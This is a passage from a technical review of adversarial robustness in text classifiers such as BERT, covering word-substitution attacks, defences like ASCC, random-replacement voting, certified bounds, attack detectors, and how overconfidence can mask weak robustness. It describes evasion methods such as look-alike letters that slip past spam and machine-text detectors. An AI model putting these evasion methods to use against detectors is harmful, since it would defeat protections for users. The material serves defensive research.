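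*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) limits the shifts in a word's vector to the region between the word and its synonyms. Suppose vectors have two numbers, a word lies at (0, 0), and its two synonyms lie at (3, 0) and (0, 1). A circle centred on the word needs a radius of 3 to include both synonyms, so its area is about 28. The smallest rectangle with sides along the axes has an area of 3, and the triangle joining the three words has an area of 1.5. All three shapes contain every permitted word, but the triangle contains the least unnecessary space. In hundreds of dimensions, the differences are much greater.

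Their method, adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), describes any point in such a region as a weighted average of the vectors $v_j$ of the word and its synonyms:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1$$

The inner step uses gradients to find the word weights that do the most damage. An attacker can't type a blend of words weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so ASCC adds a penalty that favours putting nearly all the weight on one word. In one comparison, removing this penalty lowered accuracy under the PWWS attack from 75.7% to 61.6%.

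The next table gives accuracy on IMDb under PWWS and under an attack that uses a genetic algorithm.

| Region searched in training | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Ball | 20.1 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Box | 64.7 | 59.6 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Synonym combinations (ASCC) | 79.0 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

Like the ball, FreeLB limits its shifts by length alone, so the ball's poor results support the doubt about it. ASCC's advantage over the box is smaller on SNLI, at about one to five points. Dong and colleagues tested LSTMs, convolutional networks (CNNs) and two simpler models, so these figures don't show how well ASCC protects BERT. The defence also assumes that the attacker chooses from the synonyms used in training. It is still slow, and Yang, Wang and He (2022) say in *Robust Textual Embedding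 against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* that this kind of training takes dozens of times as long as ordinary training.

### Random replacements and voting

Hauser and colleagues avoid the attacker's search. In the first of their two steps, they use gradients to pick up to 40% of the words in each training text, choosing the most important ones, and replace each with a random word of similar meaning. The random choice favours less similar candidates because attacks tend to use those. They then train the classifier on the original and altered texts together. Training for twelve passes over AG News took about five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for adversarial training.

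The second step happens when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of each incoming text, with 40% of the words in each copy replaced at random, and adds up the logits:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{8} z_k(x_i)$$

Here $z_k(x_i)$ is the logit of class $k$ for copy $i$. Suppose an attacked positive review has a positive logit 0.3 below its negative one, so the classifier mislabels it. In the eight copies, the positive logit minus the negative one might be 1.2, 0.4, −0.5, 0.9, 1.6, −0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. These differences sum to 4.4, so the vote restores the positive label. A successful attack depends on a particular combination of words, which random replacements usually disrupt.

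| Defence | AG News: accuracy | AG News: TextFooler's success | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.0% | 97.3 | 90.5% |
| Training on random replacements | 94.8 | 52.4% | 97.1 | 29.8% |
| Training and voting | 93.8 | 3.9% | 96.6 | 4.4% |
| Voting alone | 87.9 | 10.3% | 94.5 | 6.1% |

On AG News, the two steps together cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 4% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Voting accounts for most of the drop in attack success, but without the special training it lowers accuracy by nearly seven points, because the classifier has not been trained on texts with 40% of their words replaced. The number of copies has little effect. Four copies corrected 92% of TextFooler's successful attacks on AG News, and 32 corrected 93%.

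These results come from a test that favours the defence. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the classifier without voting and applied the vote only to the finished texts, so the attack could not search for edits that survive the vote. They acknowledge this limit but expect the full system to remain difficult to attack, because random replacements make it harder to tell which words matter.

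An attacker who could query the full system might submit each candidate several times and average the results. The average would show which edits lower the chance of a correct vote, so the search could proceed as before, but with more queries. Some defences that rely on hiding or blurring such feedback lose their gains after recalibration. The attacker could also use edits that the random replacements do not undo. Hauser and colleagues gave the defence the same word-similarity limit as the attack, which a real developer would not know. A misspelled word may have no listed synonyms, in which case it would stay unchanged in all eight copies.

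*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) provides some evidence from a harder test. It describes randomness as a way to confuse the attack's search, which implies that TextFooler queried the defended classifiers. These included SAFER, which also averages predictions over copies of the text with random synonyms. TextFooler still fooled SAFER on about 30% of the correctly classified film-review sentences in MR, but on only 4% of whole IMDb reviews. However, TextFooler was not designed to attack a classifier whose answers vary from one query to the next.

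### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no edit from a specified set can change the prediction for a given text. The proof doesn't cover other edits or show that the prediction is correct. If the set includes edits that change the text's true label, the prediction should change too.

One way to obtain a proof is to calculate interval bounds. For each number in a word's vector, the method records the lowest and highest values among the word and its permitted synonyms. These ranges form the box in Dong and colleagues' comparison. The method then works out how low and how high each result can be in every layer. Suppose the correct class leads by $2a - 3b + 1$, where $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.1. The smallest possible lead combines the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$:

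$$2(0.5) - 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.7$$

The predicted label's lead stays positive, so no combination of permitted synonyms changes the label, and one calculation proves this without testing every combination. During training, the developer minimises the worst-case loss within the bounds.

The bounds become looser from layer to layer because the method does not track how numbers depend on one another. If $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1, then $a - a$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.5 and 0.5. BERT has 12 or 24 layers, and its attention mechanism multiplies uncertain numbers by one another. Yang and colleagues did not test this method on BERT because existing techniques could not give useful bounds for it. The table shows their results for smaller networks. In Yelp-5, the classifier predicts a review's rating from one to five stars.

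| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, under PWWS | Interval training | Interval training, under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDb | 89.7 | 0.6 | 81.7 | 75.9 |
| LSTM, IMDb | 89.1 | 0.2 | 77.6 | 67.5 |
| CNN, Yelp-5 | 62.7 | 1.1 | 52.1 | 47.8 |
| LSTM, Yelp-5 | 64.8 | 0.5 | 42.6 | 42.1 |

Interval training lowered accuracy on unedited text by 8 to 22 points. The figures under PWWS are measured accuracies, and the accuracy that the method can guarantee may be even lower. Yang and colleagues' own defence, which pulls the vectors of synonyms together during training, was more accurate both on unedited text and under PWWS, but it guarantees no minimum accuracy. Their CNN scored 88.1% on unedited IMDb reviews and 81.1% under PWWS.

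Random masking gives a guarantee that does not depend on the network's design, so it also works with BERT. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with all but $k$ of its $n$ words hidden, and the most common label wins. An attacker who has changed $d$ words can affect only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. The share of such copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

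With two classes, the label is safe if its share of the vote exceeds 0.5 by more than $\Delta$. If a sentence has 20 words, each copy shows two of them and the attacker changes two, $\Delta$ is 1 − 153/190, or about 0.19. A label with more than 70% of the vote is therefore safe whatever words the attacker substitutes, so the developer needs no synonym list. In practice the classifier labels only a sample of the possible copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

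The guarantee requires the classifier to work from very little text. If ten of the 20 words are visible, $\Delta$ rises to 0.76 and even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing. However, two random words are often too few to reveal the sentiment of a sentence.

SAFER also takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a text, and it can certify BERT against swaps from a synonym list. In Bao and colleagues' tests on unedited text, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 79.0% on MR, but only from 92.4% to 91.3% on IMDb. Averaging over copies increased the time per text by about three-quarters.

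### Detecting attacked texts

Many attacks replace common words with rare ones, so word frequencies can help reveal them. In Hauser and colleagues' attacks on AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement occurred 18 times. The gap was smaller for BERT-Attack, with medians of 585 and 344, because it takes replacements from a language model and has looser limits on how much they may change the meaning. Its edits should therefore be harder to detect by word frequency, and any attacker could use only common words.

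ADFAR, a defence by Bao and colleagues, combines word frequency with a detector. To build the detector, they added a second output layer to BERT and trained it to recognise texts that TextFooler had edited. If the detector flags a text, ADFAR replaces the rare words and some randomly chosen others with more common synonyms, then classifies the result. Unflagged texts keep their first label. The table compares ADFAR with other defences. Each cell gives accuracy on unedited text, then under TextFooler. DISP uses one extra model to find altered words and another to restore them.

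| Defence | MR | IMDb | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 / 16.9 | 92.4 / 12.4 | 84.0 / 11.3 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 / 34.6 | 92.2 / 34.2 | 82.3 / 33.4 |
| DISP | 82.0 / 42.2 | 91.7 / 82.0 | 76.3 / 35.1 |
| SAFER | 79.0 / 55.4 | 91.3 / 88.1 | 82.1 / 54.7 |
| ADFAR | 86.6 / 66.0 | 92.8 / 89.2 | 82.6 / 67.8 |

ADFAR had the best accuracy under attack on all three datasets and took only 15% longer per text than plain BERT. Most of the protection comes from the random replacements. When Bao and colleagues applied them to every MR text, accuracy under attack was 72.8%, higher than with the detector. The detector misses 16% of attacked texts, but it leaves most ordinary texts unchanged, which preserves accuracy on them. Although the detector was trained on TextFooler's output, ADFAR also worked against two other word-replacement attacks, with accuracies of 74.2% and 70.4% on MR.

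Other detectors use the encoder's internal vectors. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) estimated how densely the training texts cluster around a given text's vector in each layer of BERT and RoBERTa. Text from another source looked unusual from the first layer, but attacked text looked ordinary until about the tenth of 12 layers, presumably because most of its words are unchanged and the edits matter only once the network combines the words.

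Chiang and Lee also found that classifiers tend to be less confident about attacked texts than about ordinary ones. They therefore suggest first using the internal vectors to remove text from other sources, then using confidence to find attacks. Confidence is low because an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, when the wrong class is barely ahead. An attacker could remove this clue by editing until the classifier was confident in the wrong label.

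*Text-Defend* (Omar and Sukthankar) used the local outlier factor, which compares a text's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If a text is on average 6 units from its neighbours and they are 2 units from theirs, its score is about 3, whereas a typical text scores about 1. The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked texts from ordinary ones with BERT. The frequency detector, FGWS, looks for rare words that may have replaced more common ones.

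| Dataset and attack | DISP | Word frequency (FGWS) | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, genetic algorithm | 68.1 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| Yelp, misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 72.3 | 70.8 | 92.2 |
| AG News, genetic algorithm | 71.7 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| AG News, misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 67.3 | 70.9 | 93.7 |

The outlier score had the highest AUROC throughout, with the clearest lead on misspellings, which are rare but have no synonyms for a frequency detector to compare them with. The figures need some caution because several of the published detection rates are too low to fit the F1 scores beside them, unless the two come from different thresholds, and some results for Yelp and AG News are identical to the decimal. Omar and Sukthankar also warn that an attacker who knew about the detector could submit clusters of similar texts so that none would look isolated.

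### Training on some edits and testing on others

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training protects against edits not used in that training. They fine-tuned BERT to detect spam text messages, then retrained it with two kinds of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the percentage of edited spam messages that each version caught.

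| Edit | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two edits | Trained on all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (in training) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible character (in training) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Inserted space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Similar symbol, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
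| Characters that reverse the text | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely between similar edits but much less well to look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The table supports the second claim better than the first, because ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the messages with visible edits, which left little room for improvement. Its one severe weakness was look-alike letters, where training on other edits closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary BERT and the version trained on such letters.

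The test was also lenient, because Salman and colleagues made the edited messages beforehand and did not search for edits that would fool the retrained classifier. Look-alike letters are still a practical threat, because they arrived intact on both an Android phone and an iPhone, whereas the characters that reverse text did not survive sending.

Training on all types of edit lowered overall accuracy only from 99.3% to 98.9%, but the share of legitimate messages that BERT wrongly flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, false alarms make up about 5% of flagged messages with ordinary BERT and about 14% with the retrained version. Salman and colleagues also combined the version trained on two edits with two other types of classifier and flagged a message if any of the three did. This caught about 90% of the messages with look-alike letters. However, one of the three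 wrongly flags 2.9% of legitimate messages by itself, so the combination wrongly flags at least that many.

In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to tell machine-written news from human-written news. They then retrained it with machine-written texts edited in ways that ranged from typing errors to paraphrases of whole passages. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and measured how many machine-written texts it caught.

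| Edit | Adversarial training | With measures of editing added |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Changed punctuation | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Deleted letters | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Synonyms | 69.6 | 91.5 |
| Paraphrase | 51.2 | 85.4 |
| Look-alike letters | 43.5 | 92.1 |

Teja and colleagues conclude that adversarial training copes with simple noise but fails against rephrasing. This distinction does not explain all the results. The detector missed nearly half of the paraphrased texts, even though its training included paraphrases, but it did worse still on look-alike letters, which leave the wording unchanged. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test set contained only about 109 human-written texts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a single text.

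The last column shows their alternative, which first converts a text to a standard form, undoing common manipulations. It then measures how much the text has changed, for example by counting altered characters, and gives the classifier these measurements along with the text.

The improvement may come partly from the detector learning to treat signs of editing as evidence of machine writing, because the adversarial training set contained edited machine-written texts but no edited human ones. This would explain why the adversarially trained detector caught 98.7% of texts with invisible characters, more than the 94.3% of unedited texts that ModernBERT caught before the retraining. If the alternative detector learned from similar data, it might mislabel human writing that contains typos or unusual characters copied from elsewhere. Testing it on edited human writing would show whether it does.

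## When overconfidence looks like robustness

TextFooler and similar attacks choose each edit by how far it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If confidence stays near 100% whatever the edit, the search has almost no information to guide it and often fails. The classifier then scores well under attack, although edits that fool it still exist. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) showed that this can make an ordinary classifier look three times as robust as it is.

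### Why extreme confidence blocks the search

Suppose a two-class classifier scores a positive review with a gap of 3.5 between its logits, which gives a confidence of 0.971. One replacement word lowers the gap to 3.3 and another lowers it to 2.5, so confidence falls to 0.964 or 0.924. The attack keeps the second word because it lowers confidence more. If the developer divides all the logits by a temperature of 0.1, the three gaps become 35, 33 and 25, and all three confidences round to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that such models usually use. The attack can then no longer use confidence to choose between the two words, although the second still brings the review closer to a change of label.

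Raina and colleagues describe the remaining signal as very noisy. With two classes, the noise probably comes from rounding. Changing the temperature doesn't change how a two-class classifier orders texts by confidence, so with unlimited precision TextFooler would rank the words identically at any temperature. In Raina and colleagues' tests, however, the rankings for an ordinary and an overconfident version of the same model had an average correlation of only 0.29.

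A very high temperature has a similar effect, because it pushes a two-class model's confidence towards 50% on every input. Raina and colleagues made one model so underconfident that its mean confidence was 50.00007%. 32-bit arithmetic can represent only about a dozen values between that figure and 50%.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The term comes from work on images, where a defence can make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. TextFooler does not calculate gradients, but it uses changes in the model's confidence to guide its attack in the same way.

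### The false gain on film reviews

Raina and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes and attacked it with the standard versions of TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and BAE. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under attack, first for the model as its developer would run it and then after the evaluator recalibrates its confidence. All the models were 88% to 89% accurate on unedited reviews.

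| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 / 17.8 | 20.4 / 20.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 |
| Ordinary, temperature lowered | 54.4 / 17.8 | 59.3 / 20.5 | 65.6 / 21.6 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 47.2 / 18.8 | 53.0 / 21.4 | 59.1 / 21.1 |
| DDi-AT (adversarial training) | 56.5 / 18.4 | 61.1 / 23.1 | 66.7 / 22.9 |

The clearest example is in the second row. Lowering the temperature changes no predicted labels, so every edit that fools the ordinary model also fools the low-temperature model. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, and recalibration brought it back to 17.8%.

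Lowering the temperature also raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT and from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa. On AG News, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 84.8%, which would look like a nearly complete defence. The effect was much smaller with BAE, where accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%. A possible reason is that many of BAE's successes need only one edit. The attacker can find such an edit by checking whether the label changes, without using the model's confidence.

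### How gradient normalisation causes overconfidence

Nobody lowered the temperature of the DDi-AT model. Its overconfidence came from the training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, which Latorre and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on images. Ordinary adversarial training updates the weights to resist one damaging version of each example, and this can make the model more vulnerable to other versions. DDi-AT finds several damaging versions, combines their gradients into one direction $\gamma$, and takes a step of fixed length $\beta$ in that direction:

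$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\frac{\gamma}{\|\gamma\|}$$

Dividing by the gradient's length is called gradient normalisation. Raina and colleagues trained the same model with and without it. With normalisation, mean confidence was 99.97% on unedited reviews and 99.91% on reviews edited by PWWS. Without it, the figures were 96.98% and 86.16%. Adding normalisation to ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial training, had the same effect.

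Their experiment identifies the cause but not how it works. Normalisation probably removes the extra weight that mistakes normally have in training. Suppose a model labels all eight texts in a batch correctly, each with a gap of 6 between the logits. The average slope of the loss is then about 0.0025, so without normalisation the batch would barely widen the gaps. If the model gets one of the eight wrong by the same gap, the average slope is about 0.12 in the opposite direction, which strongly discourages large gaps. Normalisation gives both gradients the same length, and since most batches late in training contain no mistakes, the gaps keep growing.

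Some DDi-AT settings improved robustness, but the uncalibrated scores hid the gains. Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps DDi-AT takes to find each damaging version. With three steps, recalibration reduced accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 23.1%; with seven, it reduced accuracy from 40.1% to 31.2%. A developer comparing only the uncalibrated scores would have chosen the less robust model.

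### Recalibrating before an attack

Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test include recalibration. The evaluator fits a temperature to validation examples and runs the attack on the rescaled model. The evaluator then scores the original model on the resulting texts, since any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

Recalibration lowers a robustness score only to the extent that overconfidence had inflated it. Several common defences, tested without gradient normalisation, scored the same before and after recalibration. Accuracy under TextFooler was 19.5% with FreeLB and 22.4% after training on texts edited by DeepWordBug. ASCC, which had protected LSTMs well in Dong and colleagues' tests, scored 15.1%, slightly below the undefended DeBERTa's 17.8%. These defences did better on AG News, where ASCC raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 49.8% and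 FreeLB raised it to 44.1%.

The evaluator also needs to check that the recalibration worked. It lowered the overconfident model's mean confidence from 99.98% to 90.4%, close to the model's accuracy of 89.0%. But it left the underconfident model's mean confidence at 50.00004%, and that model's accuracy under DeepWordBug hardly changed (32.2% before, 31.5% after). Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug most reduced accuracy on validation examples. Using that temperature reduced accuracy under attack to 22.0%. This search is much slower because it repeats the attack at every temperature it tries.

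The published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) can't be used to judge the recalibration. The ordinary model's reported ECE is 48.8 points, but a model with a mean confidence of 97.1% and an accuracy of 89.0% cannot have an ECE above 14 points. The attack results don't depend on the reported ECE.

Recalibration may be harder for an outside attacker than for an evaluator, because it requires the logits, which the attacker cannot recover from a probability that has rounded to 1. Reusing edits found on another model is a weak substitute. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that TextFooler had produced against the ordinary model, it labelled 52.5% of them correctly. Extreme confidence may therefore slow some real attackers, much as hiding the confidence would, but not those who need only the predicted label.

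### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also found a use of temperature that improved robustness after recalibration. They divided the logits by a temperature $T$ while calculating the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At $T = 200$, a gap of 3 between two logits gives a probability of only 0.504, and the gap has to reach about 600 to give 0.95. The developer stops dividing the logits by $T$ after training, so the finished model is extremely overconfident and also appears more robust than it is. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% after.

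The 26.8% is still eight points better than the result of training at the usual temperature of 1. The table compares the two on Rotten Tomatoes, with recalibration and gradient normalisation in both cases.

| Training temperature | Unedited | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| 200 | 87.6 | 35.8 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Accuracy on unedited reviews fell by one point. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the standard deviation over three runs was 4.6 points for TextFooler. BERT and RoBERTa also had smaller gains of about six points at a temperature of 100. Combining the high temperature with adversarial training helped too, for example raising accuracy under TextFooler from 17.7% to 24.6% for a model trained with gradient-based shifts to the word vectors.

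Results on other datasets were mixed. The next table gives DeBERTa's results at whichever higher temperature gave the best accuracy under TextFooler. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable; in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases; and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

| Dataset | Training examples | Best temperature | TextFooler, before → after | Unedited, before → after |
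|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 10 | 38.8 → 43.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10 | 5.4 → 9.2 | 83.7 → 84.2 |
| Twitter emotions | 16,000 | 200 | 6.5 → 11.8 | 92.7 → 85.7 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 50 | 20.7 → 23.5 | 93.2 → 93.0 |

Picking the best of several temperatures makes the method look better than it would with a temperature chosen in advance. On MRPC, using a temperature of 50 instead of 10 lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 31.9%, well below the starting point. The gain on Twitter emotions came with a seven-point loss on unedited tweets.

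Raina and colleagues found that training at a temperature of 20 made the classifier less robust on AG News with 96,000 training examples. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.5% to 23.5%. When they trained on only 10,000 of those examples, the same temperature raised accuracy under attack from 32.3% to 38.3%. Robustness improved little on QNLI, the other large dataset. High-temperature training may therefore help mainly when labelled data is scarce, but two large datasets are too few to be sure.

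Raina and colleagues suggest that the method works by pushing the logits of different classes further apart, so that an attacker has to change them by more to reach a different label. They show that the logits do spread out, but this can't be a sufficient explanation, because lowering the temperature of a finished model also spreads its logits without improving its real robustness. Robustness depends on the size of the gap between logits relative to how far a word swap can move it, and they did not measure this. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

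Another explanation is that a high temperature changes which examples drive training. At a temperature of 1, a text that the model classifies correctly with a gap of 3 pulls on the logits with a strength of 0.047, while a text that it gets wrong by the same gap pulls with a strength of 0.953. At a temperature of 200, before the gaps have grown, the two strengths are in the ratio 0.496 to 0.504. Training then pushes almost as strongly to widen the gap on texts the model already classifies correctly as to correct its mistakes. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) derives this effect mathematically for image classifiers, but nobody has shown that it causes the gains on text.

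Xuan and colleagues' image experiments also show how misleading a single attack can be. They trained a classifier at a temperature of 100 and attacked it at a temperature of 1, without recalibration. It kept 94.3% accuracy under PGD, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, compared with 0% for a classifier trained at a temperature of 1. Under C&W, which in its original form compares logits instead of probabilities, it kept only 37.3%, compared with 19.2%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD result to better robustness, but it is close to the 95.1% on unedited images and far above the C&W result, which suggests masking.

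### Label smoothing as a defence

Label smoothing reduces overconfidence by lowering the target probability of the correct class during training. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether it also protects BERT from attack, using strong smoothing that sets the target at about 78% for two classes. The table gives attack success rates without and with smoothing for SemAttack, a white-box attack, and for TextFooler and BAE, which are black-box attacks.

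| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| AG News | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 |
| MR | 92.5 → 92.0 | 62.1 → 61.2 | 83.2 → 76.3 |
| SNLI | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 |

Smoothing barely reduced accuracy on unedited text. The large gains in robustness were against SemAttack. On MR and SNLI, the black-box attacks worked about as well as before, and even on Yelp, TextFooler fooled the smoothed BERT on 93% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. The table therefore only partly supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that smoothing significantly improves robustness.

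None of these tests recalibrated the smoothed classifier before attacking it. For TextFooler on the two-class datasets, recalibration would probably change little, because changing the temperature keeps the candidate edits in the same order. Rounding is also unlikely to have hidden the effects of edits, since the smoothed classifier's mean confidence on SST-2 texts that fooled it was 64%, far from the extremes where this happens. The modest gains on Yelp and SST-2 are therefore probably real, at least against this attack.

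The gains against SemAttack are more doubtful. SemAttack follows the C&W attack, which balances changing the prediction against keeping the edit small. Smoothing shrinks the logits, so the attack may put less weight on changing the prediction unless the attacker rebalances the two goals. Recalibration would test this explanation by restoring the scale of the logits.

Label smoothing can also make image classifiers look more robust than they are. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with even stronger smoothing. It kept about 75% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% without smoothing. Three stronger attacks, which mostly try several starting points, cut its accuracy to 25.0%, 6.9% and 0.15%. An adversarially trained classifier scored between 49% and 51% under PGD and all three stronger attacks, as one would expect of a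 real defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) likewise finds that label smoothing can mask gradients and inflate the measured robustness of adversarially trained image models.

### Better calibration without better robustness

A method can also improve calibration on ordinary text but leave robustness unchanged. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty inside an already trained BERT classifier. It runs ten passes of dropout sampling and measures how much each token's input vector varies between them, then uses this variation to shrink the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others.

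On SST-2, Hossain and colleagues swapped a random 5% of the characters and compared UAT-LITE with plain BERT.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, swapped | ECE, clean | ECE, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.0 | 81.6 | 6.2 | 13.3 |
| UAT-LITE | 92.2 | 81.2 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

UAT-LITE was slightly better calibrated than BERT on clean text, but the swaps lowered both classifiers' accuracy by about ten points and left them equally overconfident. The small advantage on clean text is also unreliable, because UAT-LITE had a higher ECE than BERT on SST-2 (6.1 against 5.3) in the main experiments, which averaged five runs. UAT-LITE lowered the average ECE across three datasets from 10.7 to 9.6, while temperature scaling lowered it to 3.7. It also took almost 23 times as long as BERT to process a batch.

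Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that calibration methods are not in themselves defences against attack. Their test was also mild, since random swaps resemble typing errors. An attack that searched for the most damaging swaps would probably lower both classifiers' accuracy further.
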